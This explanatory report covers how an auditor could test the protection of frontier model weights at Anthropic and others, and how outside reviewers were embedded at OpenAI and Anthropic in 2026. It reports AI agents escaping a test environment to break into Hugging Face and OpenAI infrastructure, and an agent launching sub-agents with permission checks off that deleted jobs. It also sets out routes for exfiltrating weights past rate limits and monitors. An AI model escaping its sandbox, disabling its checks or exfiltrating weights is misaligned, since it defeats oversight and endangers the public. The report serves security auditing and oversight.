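Model weights are far larger than the documents Linwei Ding copied, so developers protect them with some measures that would not have stopped him. Auditors therefore need different tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough about its measures for an auditor to plan those tests, though it keeps some important details secret.

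### Which promises apply now

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and activated the third level when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main measures among more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software, and staff have only the access their role requires. Bandwidth limits, which Anthropic called "preliminary", restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The offices have several layers of security, with monitoring and rules for guests.

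These were the measures in May 2025, and Anthropic has not promised to keep each of them. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits it to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The policy describes the security protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and allows the specifics to change as long as the measures stay at least as robust. Anthropic could therefore replace the bandwidth limits with something it considered just as good.

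The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It promises to keep following the practices described there or to report noteworthy changes, so the latest report is a better starting point for an auditor than the 2025 list. According to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 report lists ten controls for the weights. They include the bandwidth limits, two-person approval and approved software from 2025, along with hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts and limits on where in the cloud staff may store data, but none of the ten concerns buildings.

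Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. A caveat could be trivial, or it could reveal that the bandwidth limits cover only one of several clusters. An auditor should ask for the unredacted text before planning any tests.

Other commitments have weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security roughly at RAND's SL4 is now one of the recommendations for more dangerous models, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

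### The employees ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and some insiders. It does not cover "sophisticated insiders" or state programmes that specifically target the company. In 2025, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as those who have access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. According to rud.is, the August 2026 report still excludes sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic states that no leading developer can reliably stop the most capable state attackers.

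Anthropic says the weapons risk behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considers this more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and thinks the few employees able to steal the weights add little to the risk. This is a weak reason for leaving these employees out, because just one of them could give everyone an unguarded model by posting the weights online. RAND's experts also regarded insiders as a significant danger.

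An auditor who finds that Anthropic meets its own standard should state whom the standard is meant to protect the weights from. Otherwise, readers might assume that it protects them from the engineers who work with them.

### What outsiders have reviewed

Anthropic reports that third-party audits of its initial ASL-3 design produced important suggestions for improvement, but it does not name the auditors or describe the suggestions. The company also holds several security certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, that required outsiders to audit parts of its security. The certificates alone do not show whether anyone tested the bandwidth limits.

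The 2025 standard called for plans to audit controls by sampling and have independent experts test them. The current policy does not repeat that requirement. It provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time without learning whether anyone can copy the weights.

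Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that passes the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that outsiders cannot judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). METR's earlier external review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered a different part of the February report.

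Anthropic may also have commissioned private security reviews, but outsiders cannot rely on a review without knowing its scope and results. The policy requires external reviewers to be experts in evaluating dangerous AI behaviour, which is a different skill from testing storage systems. However, it allows Anthropic to divide a report among several reviewers, so a security specialist could review the part about weights.

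### Evidence for each claim

The table shows how an auditor could check the five main claims.

| Claim | Best remote evidence | What it assumes | What a visit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Match every recorded opening of the weights with an approval | The log covers every copy | Private interviews; whether staff leave security keys in unattended laptops |
| Restricted software | Pick a laptop from the company's list and watch it refuse a harmless unapproved program | The list includes every device | Pick a laptop from a desk and check whether it is on the list |
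| Access limits | Watch staff retrieve all permissions directly from the cloud system; try a login from a forbidden location | The auditor knows about every cloud account | Unlisted machines and unlocked screens |
| Outbound bandwidth limits | Send a large dummy file and watch the speed and the alarms | Data can leave only through the connections tested | Extra cables, wireless equipment and removable drives |
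| Physical protection | Floor plans, visitor logs, camera recordings and reports of past break-in tests | The records match the building | Doors, guards, cabinets and the way staff treat strangers |

Remote evidence can be strong for the first four claims, and auditors need a visit mainly to check whether the lists are complete. Physical protection is the exception, because the remote evidence for it is mostly someone else's description of the building.

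Two-person approval can't cover every use of the weights, because the machines that answer customers' questions load them at every start and nobody can approve each load by hand. An employee who can change the software on these machines might make them copy the weights elsewhere without requesting access. Anthropic addresses this by requiring extra reviews for some code changes. Besides the one-approval test described earlier, an auditor should submit a harmless change to the loading software without the required review.

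The software restrictions have a similar gap. An approved program such as Python can run any script, and AI researchers need Python. Anthropic claims only that its device protections block "less sophisticated malware", so a test with an unapproved program supports that claim but not a stronger one. The auditor could also run a harmless script that tries to read a protected dummy file.

A list of who can reach the weights should also include AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. rud.is describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, and staff noticed only because of the damage. They would have been less likely to notice an agent copying a file.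 Anthropic has since added blocks that would very likely have prevented this incident, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

The auditor also needs the company's list of exceptions, because a rule can work in every test while a forgotten exception lets one team avoid it. In 2025, Anthropic included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some existed.

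### How long a theft would take

A bandwidth limit slows the theft of a large file. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. This is an illustrative figure, not the size of any Claude model. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the file would take 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹, or 8,000 seconds.

| Speed leaving the system | Whole file (1 terabyte) | Compressed to a quarter (250 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
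| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The right-hand column matters because weights often use 16 bits each, so the usable four-bit copies that RAND warned about take up a quarter of the space. A developer that relies on having 93 days may have only 23. The auditor should ask which compressed versions still work and base the calculation on the smallest of those.

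Limiting the transfer rate helps only if the security team detects and stops an unusual transfer before it finishes. If that takes the team a week (604,800 seconds), sending even the compressed file of 2 × 10¹² bits must take at least as long, so the limit can be at most about 3.3 megabits per second.

That figure applies to all the thief's routes combined. Ten machines that can each send 1 megabit per second could move the compressed file in 2.3 days, even though each stays within its own limit. An auditor should ask whether the company limits each connection, each machine or the whole cluster.

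Legitimate traffic makes a low limit hard to enforce. A service that sent customers a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would use 32 megabits per second for its answers alone, almost ten times the limit just calculated. A thief who controlled the service and hid stolen data in 1% of that traffic could send out the compressed weights in about 72 days. The company therefore needs a separate way to check outgoing answers for hidden data.

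Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). The company's stated purpose is to detect attackers who secretly modify a model. A strict enough check might also detect data hidden in an answer, since that data would probably make the answer differ from what the model should have produced.

A remote auditor can test the limit on data transfers with a dummy file of random data, which doesn't shrink when compressed. An engineer sends the file at full speed while the auditor checks that the transfer slows down and the alarm reaches the security team. The engineer then sends more data over several days, just below the speed that triggers the alarm, as a patient thief might.

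The auditor needs the true size of the weights to set the right limit. Anthropic treats model size as confidential, so external reviewers may not publish it. An auditor could instead publish how many days a theft would take at the permitted speed, but not the speed itself, because readers could calculate the size from the two.

### Routes around the limit

The arithmetic applies only if the weights leave through the connection that the company has limited. A network limit would not affect someone who copied the weights to a portable drive and carried it out in a pocket. At one gigabyte per second, copying the whole terabyte would take about 17 minutes.

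Weights can also leave by routes that look like ordinary work. An administrator might share a stored copy with another account at the same cloud provider, so the file never crosses the company's outgoing connection. The company may exempt backup systems and links between data centres from the limit because they need high speeds. A technician may take away a failed drive that still holds readable data.

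The auditor should ask for a diagram of every connection and look for anything missing from it. Bills from network suppliers can reveal a network connection that the diagram omits, and cloud records can reveal shared copies. At the data centre, the auditor can trace cables from a machine that holds the weights, check whether its USB ports work, and follow a failed drive from the rack to the shredder.

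Relying on the diagram alone is risky. thezvi notes that Anthropic's models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times in evaluation runs, and that the company discovered this only in a later large-scale review. Those were test environments, but the same kind of mistake where weights are stored would make a bandwidth limit useless. An auditor can test for it in a few seconds by trying to open an outside website from a supposedly closed machine.

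A second incident shows how a safeguard can be missing on one route while it works elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic processed these exchanges over eleven months without the filters. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, according to rud.is. An auditor who tested the main service would have found the filters working and had no record to alert them to the gap. Bandwidth limits likewise need a test on every route and proof that each route's alarm still sends alerts.

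### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the software and settings it is running. It lets a remote auditor check a machine without trusting the administrator who shares the screen. The ten controls that rud.is lists do not include it, but a developer could add it.

The check depends on a secret key that the manufacturer places inside the chip. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise signatures made with that key. The process then has four steps:

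1. The auditor sends the machine a new random number, so that the machine cannot answer with an old statement.
2. The chip reports its measurement. While the machine was starting, it calculated a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it and combined the fingerprints into one value. Changing any piece would change that value.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with its secret key.
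4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with an approved value.

To set the approved value, someone has to read the software, decide that it is safe and calculate its fingerprint. If the developer simply supplies the value, a match proves only that the machine is running the software the developer chose. Approved software may also contain a flaw that lets a thief in after the machine has started, and the measurement usually won't change when that happens.

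A successful check is good evidence that a genuine chip started with particular software, but it does not establish where the chip is. The machine being checked could pass the auditor's question to a different genuine machine and return its answer. On a visit, the auditor can disconnect the machine and see whether the answers stop.

Attestation is more effective when the company stores the weights encrypted and releases the decryption key only to machines that pass. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it without the key. The auditor can test this by changing the software on a spare machine and confirming that the machine cannot get the key.

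Even then, attestation cannot prove that no other copy of the weights exists. Each chip's attestation covers only its own machine, so even if 10,000 machines pass, a stolen copy could be running on a machine that auditors didn't check or be stored on a disconnected drive. Someone could also have copied the weights before they were encrypted, because the training cluster had to hold them in readable form. Auditors therefore still need the completeness tests described earlier.

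In February 2026, Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing, which combines encryption with attestation, throughout a model's development. By April, it had two long-term security projects under way: the output check and a prototype of highly secure working conditions.

### When the weights sit in someone else's building

A developer that rents its computers may be unable to let an auditor into the data centre. The cloud provider has other customers to protect, and the developer's contract may give it no right to bring visitors. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including access approval, separation from other customers and protection against insiders, but an auditor still needs evidence that each partner complies.

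The usual substitute for a visit is the provider's SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the provider's security controls. Customers can usually read the report under a confidentiality agreement. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the firm's tests and any failures.

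A SOC 2 report can include or exclude the provider's subcontractors. For example, a cloud company might rent a hall in a building whose landlord employs the guards. If the report includes the landlord, the accounting firm has tested the guards' work. If it excludes the landlord, the report only names the service and lists the controls the landlord should have. Readers then need the landlord's own report for any evidence of how well the entrance is guarded.

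A developer's SOC 2 report may exclude its cloud provider. An auditor who accepts that report without asking what it excludes could approve the protection of the weights even though no one has checked the building where they are stored.

When reading a provider's report, the auditor should compare it with the developer's actual arrangements:

- Does it cover the buildings and services that hold the weights?
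- Does the period include the months under audit, or did the cluster open afterwards?
- Which subcontractors does it exclude?
- Which tests failed, and what did the provider do about them?
- Which controls does it leave to the customer, and has the developer put them in place?

The developer often controls who can access its storage, so even a perfect report on the provider would not show whether the developer had given too many people access. General SOC 2 criteria also do not require the bandwidth limits that help protect weights. If the provider enforces those limits, the auditor needs to test them separately.

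rud.is reports that Anthropic itself expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computers from providers whose security is unevenly developed. One provider's good report is no evidence about the others. An auditor with little time should probably start with the newest provider, whose report is least likely to cover a full year of the developer's use.

Anthropic (2026) updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October, adding goals for data-centre physical security because it is building its own sites. It aims to achieve a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 2027, though these are public goals rather than firm commitments. Visits to its own sites would be easier to arrange because Anthropic could allow them without asking a cloud provider. However, it would lose the provider's SOC 2 report as evidence and would need someone to inspect the buildings.

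Office visits can start sooner. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to sweep its premises for hidden listening devices and hire people to test its physical defences (Anthropic, 2026). The 2025 description of its physical security mentions neither measure. An auditor can remotely request the dates and results of any past sweeps and then, with senior management's permission, try to enter an office unannounced.

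### Checking the weights without holding them

An auditor almost never needs a copy of the weights to check how a company protects them. The tests above use permissions, logs and dummy files. Giving the auditor a real copy would create another copy that could be stolen, on a computer that is probably less secure than the developer's.

Sometimes the auditor has to confirm that a protected file really contains the weights, since a company could demonstrate its security on the wrong file. An engineer can calculate the file's cryptographic fingerprint while the auditor watches, then do the same for the file loaded by the service customers use. If the fingerprints match, the files are identical, and the auditor can confirm this without learning anything useful about the weights.

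Fingerprints are less useful for finding stray copies, because compressing the weights or changing a single number produces a different fingerprint. The auditor should also search for unusually large files and ask what they are. If nobody can explain one, a specialist may have to compare its contents with the original weights.

This is one of the few cases that call for deeper access. Another is testing whether a compressed version still works well enough to be worth stealing. The company can provide this access through a secure remote environment or in a locked room on its premises. In the remote environment, the auditor logs in to a restricted desktop that blocks downloading, copying and printing. In the room, the auditor uses a company computer without an internet connection and leaves phones outside.

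| | Secure remote environment | Locked room on site |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger to the company | A stolen login, or someone photographing the auditor's screen | A hidden camera or drive |
| Work that suits it | Repeated tests over weeks | A short inspection of the most sensitive files |
| Specialists | Can join from anywhere | Must travel |
| Isolated networks | Needs a connection that weakens the isolation | Can work without one |
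| Danger to the auditor's independence | The company can record every command | The company can also watch and overhear the auditor |

The remote environment is better for most of this work because a strange result often leads to another test, which the auditor can run the next day. Anthropic can limit the risk by denying the auditor direct access to the weights and allowing only approved comparisons. A locked room on site makes more sense if the auditor must see material that would be valuable even as a photograph, such as the design of the security system.

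If Anthropic isolates more of its systems, auditors would have to do more of their work on site. Anthropic has built a prototype of isolated networks and plans to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. The prototype's original design included "green lines", a small number of permitted remote connections. An auditor might be given one, but would have to show that the benefit justified the extra route into the network. Anthropic also notes that it gave little attention to physical controls to match the prototype's network isolation, so an on-site auditor should not assume the room is secure just because its computers are offline.

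Whether the audit is remote or on-site, Anthropic owns the machine and could show the auditor a prepared copy of the system. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the files, supplying the test program and repeating a few results on the live system while staff watch.

The company and the auditor must also agree on what may leave the environment. The company has good reason to remove secrets from the auditor's notes but should not be able to remove conclusions that embarrass it. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its Risk Reports are a reasonable model. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how the company handled the review.

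## Outside reviewers inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

An auditor would need Anthropic's permission to run nearly all of the tests above at the company. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let some outside researchers work at their offices for between six days and about three weeks, and both companies have since agreed to more.

These embedded reviews mainly concern how AI models behave and whether a company's internal safeguards catch bad behaviour. They are good evidence of what access a developer will grant and on what conditions. They do not prove that model weights or training data are secure, because none of the completed reviews was designed to check that.

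### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation on OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and one Redwood researcher. They planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They had seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

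The agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, and a later episode in which agents compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A data security auditor would probably have started with that episode. OpenAI also engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but they worked for OpenAI.

The three reviewers could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which were chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers pointed out that this selection left gaps. On their last visit, they received a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first.

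They then tested whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from a log of what the agents had written to one another, and looked in the set for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This test works like reading a serial number in the server room and looking for it on the company's list. OpenAI also supplied the message log, which weakens the test because the two sources were not fully independent.

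The reviewers also could not question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They got more transcripts instead, and OpenAI raised the rate at which they could use another model to read them from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied similar trade-offs in simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Extra data and computing power helped more than access to a model's internals when the auditor was measuring how differently the model treated two groups of people, but access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to catch a developer passing off false answers as the model's own. None of the experiments involved data security, but the second result is a reason to doubt that more files from the company under review can make up for poor access.

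OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public one. METR states that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that its worry about deterring companies from inviting investigators in future affected its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, and its admission at least lets readers take that worry into account.

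### The escorted pilot

While that investigation was under way, METR and Redwood were also running a separate pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report for Reuters that each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". They found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored and restricted its internal agents.

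OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the summary's brevity is due to OpenAI's redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. The IRS would want evidence before closing a critical or significant finding. The conclusions came out about ten weeks after the review ended and cover the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review.

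An earlier, smaller review took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks there trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, calls it the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. The table compares the three completed reviews; a dash marks a term that remains unclear.

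| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI pilot | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | One | Two | Three |
| Duration | Three weeks | 21 July to 11 August | Six days over three visits |
| Systems | Part of the agent monitoring | Internal code, documentation and agent monitoring | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI |
| Interviews | – | Some technical staff | Nine researchers |
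| Devices | – | OpenAI's, kept on the premises | – |
| Publication | Findings included in a wider METR report | Broad summary of a 61-page internal report | Detailed report |
| Redaction | Some context removed without marking each omission | Reviewers could not independently disclose redactions | Reviewers could say whether important material was missing |

At OpenAI, the reviewers who saw the company's code published a summary, while those who worked from data the company had prepared published a detailed report. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a company that is nervous about deep access may well ask for a vaguer report in return, so an auditor should agree on the form of the report before accepting access.

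### Anthropic's pledge

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside reviewers on a continuing basis. Charnock and colleagues write that the reviewers would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or dangerous to security, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

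The same month, the company announced Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report, according to Reuters. Security specialists said in comments published by Global Security Mag on 16 October that the company has also agreed to give METR employee-level access, with a team of six.

METR and Faculty may end up with different rights. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get used to each other. METR is in the first group. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, a favourable report from Faculty deserves less weight, since Anthropic could have refused to approve a critical one. A right of approval also seems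 to conflict with Amodei's statement that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control".

"Employee-level access" is a loose measure because employees' access varies so much. Most of Anthropic's staff, for instance, presumably cannot open the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, such as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models follow their developers' intentions. For an audit of the weights, the closest match would be someone on the security team who can read the access logs and storage settings.

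### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (Infobae, 2026) adds the details of Transluce's task.

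| Reviewer | Task | People and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| Goodfire | Finding problems during training by analysing the inside of models | Researchers who specialise in how models work internally |
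| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a test of its monitors is also planned | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough; in 2027, how it uses them to decide on releases | – |

All four may publish findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information. METR has unusual freedom to set its own priorities and decide what to try next within its chosen training run. Goodfire has the least independent role. It writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much evidence that they are.

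None of the four tasks concerns theft, but Apollo will see OpenAI's training data and code, which are among the company's most sensitive material. Because OpenAI has agreed to this access, it would struggle to argue that a security auditor cannot see a list of where it stores the same data.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has promised not to withhold anything merely for being unfavourable, but Apollo may find that promise hard to check, since an embarrassing file can also contain a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer give a specific reason for each refusal. If the reviewer could also publish the number of refusals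 and the reasons, readers would have some idea of what was missing.

The deal is only a start by Apollo's own principles. For a truly independent assessment, Apollo wants the same access as an employee, including the relevant data, logs and documentation, so that a developer cannot hide unfavourable information. OpenAI agreed to only part of this. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo also considers it essential to be able to explain the deal's terms and limits in public, which OpenAI accepted.

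Apollo Research also wants the training records because it argues that tests of a finished model are not enough to assess whether the model is scheming. It says outsiders should also examine earlier versions, the training itself and how the developer responded to warning signs. Security auditors face a similar problem, since the current list of people with access to the weights may be short because someone removed names last week, and only the list's history would show that.

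### What working in the building adds

Charnock and colleagues see deeper access to sensitive information as the main benefit of embedded reviews. On site, a company can provide that access through its own devices and supervised rooms, without sending login details over the internet. Reviewers can also sit in on meetings, read internal discussions, and ask questions as they arise. Staff often know things about a system that nobody has written down, and a reviewer who sees the work can compare it with the official description.

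In a completed review at Anthropic, METR found a weakness that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. At OpenAI, the reviewers returned for a second visit partly to ask how the company had put its datasets together, and they changed their next requests based on the answers.

Neither example shows that the reviewers had to be on site. A reviewer at home with the same code, the same permissions and a phone might have found the weakness at Anthropic, and a call could have settled the questions about the datasets. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded reviewers could in theory work remotely, as many employees do. The evidence for the value of deep access is much stronger than the evidence for the value of being on site, and nobody has yet compared an on-site team with a remote team that had equal access.

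Being on site probably matters most for questions the reviewer would not have thought to ask. Suppose a reviewer requests a list of every machine that holds model weights and receives 40 names. At lunch, an engineer complains that the old research cluster, which isn't on the list, is full because last year's model is still on it. The engineer is only complaining about space and would never have raised it in a scheduled interview about storage policy.

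Charnock and colleagues warn that having reviewers on site may lead employees to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the reviewers cannot see. An escort presumably makes this worse. The reviewers may also overhear secrets unrelated to their task, which is one reason companies want escorts.

### Who may speak to the reviewers

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's November agreements concerns reviewers' access to employees and their internal discussions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees. She also says that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the chat system where staff discuss their work.

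Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

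That last procedure limits what Apollo can publish, because Apollo cannot use information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions. Some check is reasonable, because one engineer's remark may be wrong or out of date. But a request for confirmation may reveal who made the remark, particularly if few people could have known it.

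A list of approved interviewees seriously restricts a data security audit. The IRS's specialists can question any guard or custodian they meet, but a company is unlikely to put such people on its list. A fairer arrangement would let the auditor pick names at random from the staff directory. The company could still refuse an interview, but the auditor would record the refusal.

Full access to Slack is harder to justify. Charnock and colleagues include internal messages among the sources a reviewer might use, but note that the same channels also contain personal information and unrelated business plans. An auditor checking how the weights are protected could learn a lot from just the channels where the security team handles alerts and engineers ask for exceptions to the rules. For example, if someone asked to turn off a limit for one night, the auditor would want to know whether anyone turned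 it back on.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak says the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach'* (2026). Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that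 he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to the company's safety leadership, the three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes, denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns, and repeats the company's commitment to embedding outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

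OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle who is right. Either way, an employee who has read about the case has a reason to say less to the next reviewer. Before an audit begins, the company should tell staff in writing what they may discuss with the auditor, and promise not to punish honest answers within those limits. Korbak's account suggests that those limits were unclear even to the person whose job was to talk to METR. If OpenAI's account is right, written rules would also have made the violation easier to prove.

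### Who controls the report

In early autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated over what reviewers could publish. Two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

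The companies fear that reviewers will carry trade secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring reviewers from working inside two developers at once. But to judge the risk, a reader may need information that a developer regards as a trade secret. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

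GovAI's proposal would let the developer correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, followed by the developer's plan for dealing with the recommendations. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

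Their paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would distort the record. Suppose ten developers host reviews, four reviews turn out badly, and the companies block three of those. The public would see seven reports with only one bad result, a failure rate of 14% instead of the true 40%. A careful reader would notice that three reports were missing but couldn't be sure why.

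Data security reports need more redaction than most. If an auditor publishes that a particular connection out of the training cluster has no alarm, a thief learns where to go. The auditor could instead report that two of 12 connections lacked alarms and that a retest a month later found them working, and name the connections only in the private version. Because readers have to accept some redactions, it is especially important that the auditor can say where they are and whether they matter, which the summer pilot's terms did not allow.

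### Can six people review a whole company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, about METR's team at Anthropic, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents an employee receives, and he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades.

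The earlier reviews were far smaller than Apollo's. If everyone worked full time, the March review took about 15 person-days, the summer pilot 32 and the Hugging Face investigation 18. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 person-days over four months, nearly eight times the other three combined. Even that is very little compared with the work of a company whose code and permissions change every day.

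Small teams are effective in some other industries. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. But those inspectors have legal authority and detailed rules to check the plant against, and they stay at the plant long term. An AI reviewer on a four-month contract has to work out what good practice is as well as whether the company follows it.

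How much a small team can conclude depends largely on who chooses what it checks. Suppose a developer has 500 storage locations, ten of which have a serious fault, and the reviewers have time to check 100. If they choose at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one fault. If the company chooses, they can't calculate the odds this way, and 100 clean results may mean only that the company picked locations it knew were clean. Krell's objection is therefore strongest against reviews like Apollo's, where the company has to agree to the models, periods and people, and weaker when the team can draw its own sample from a complete list.

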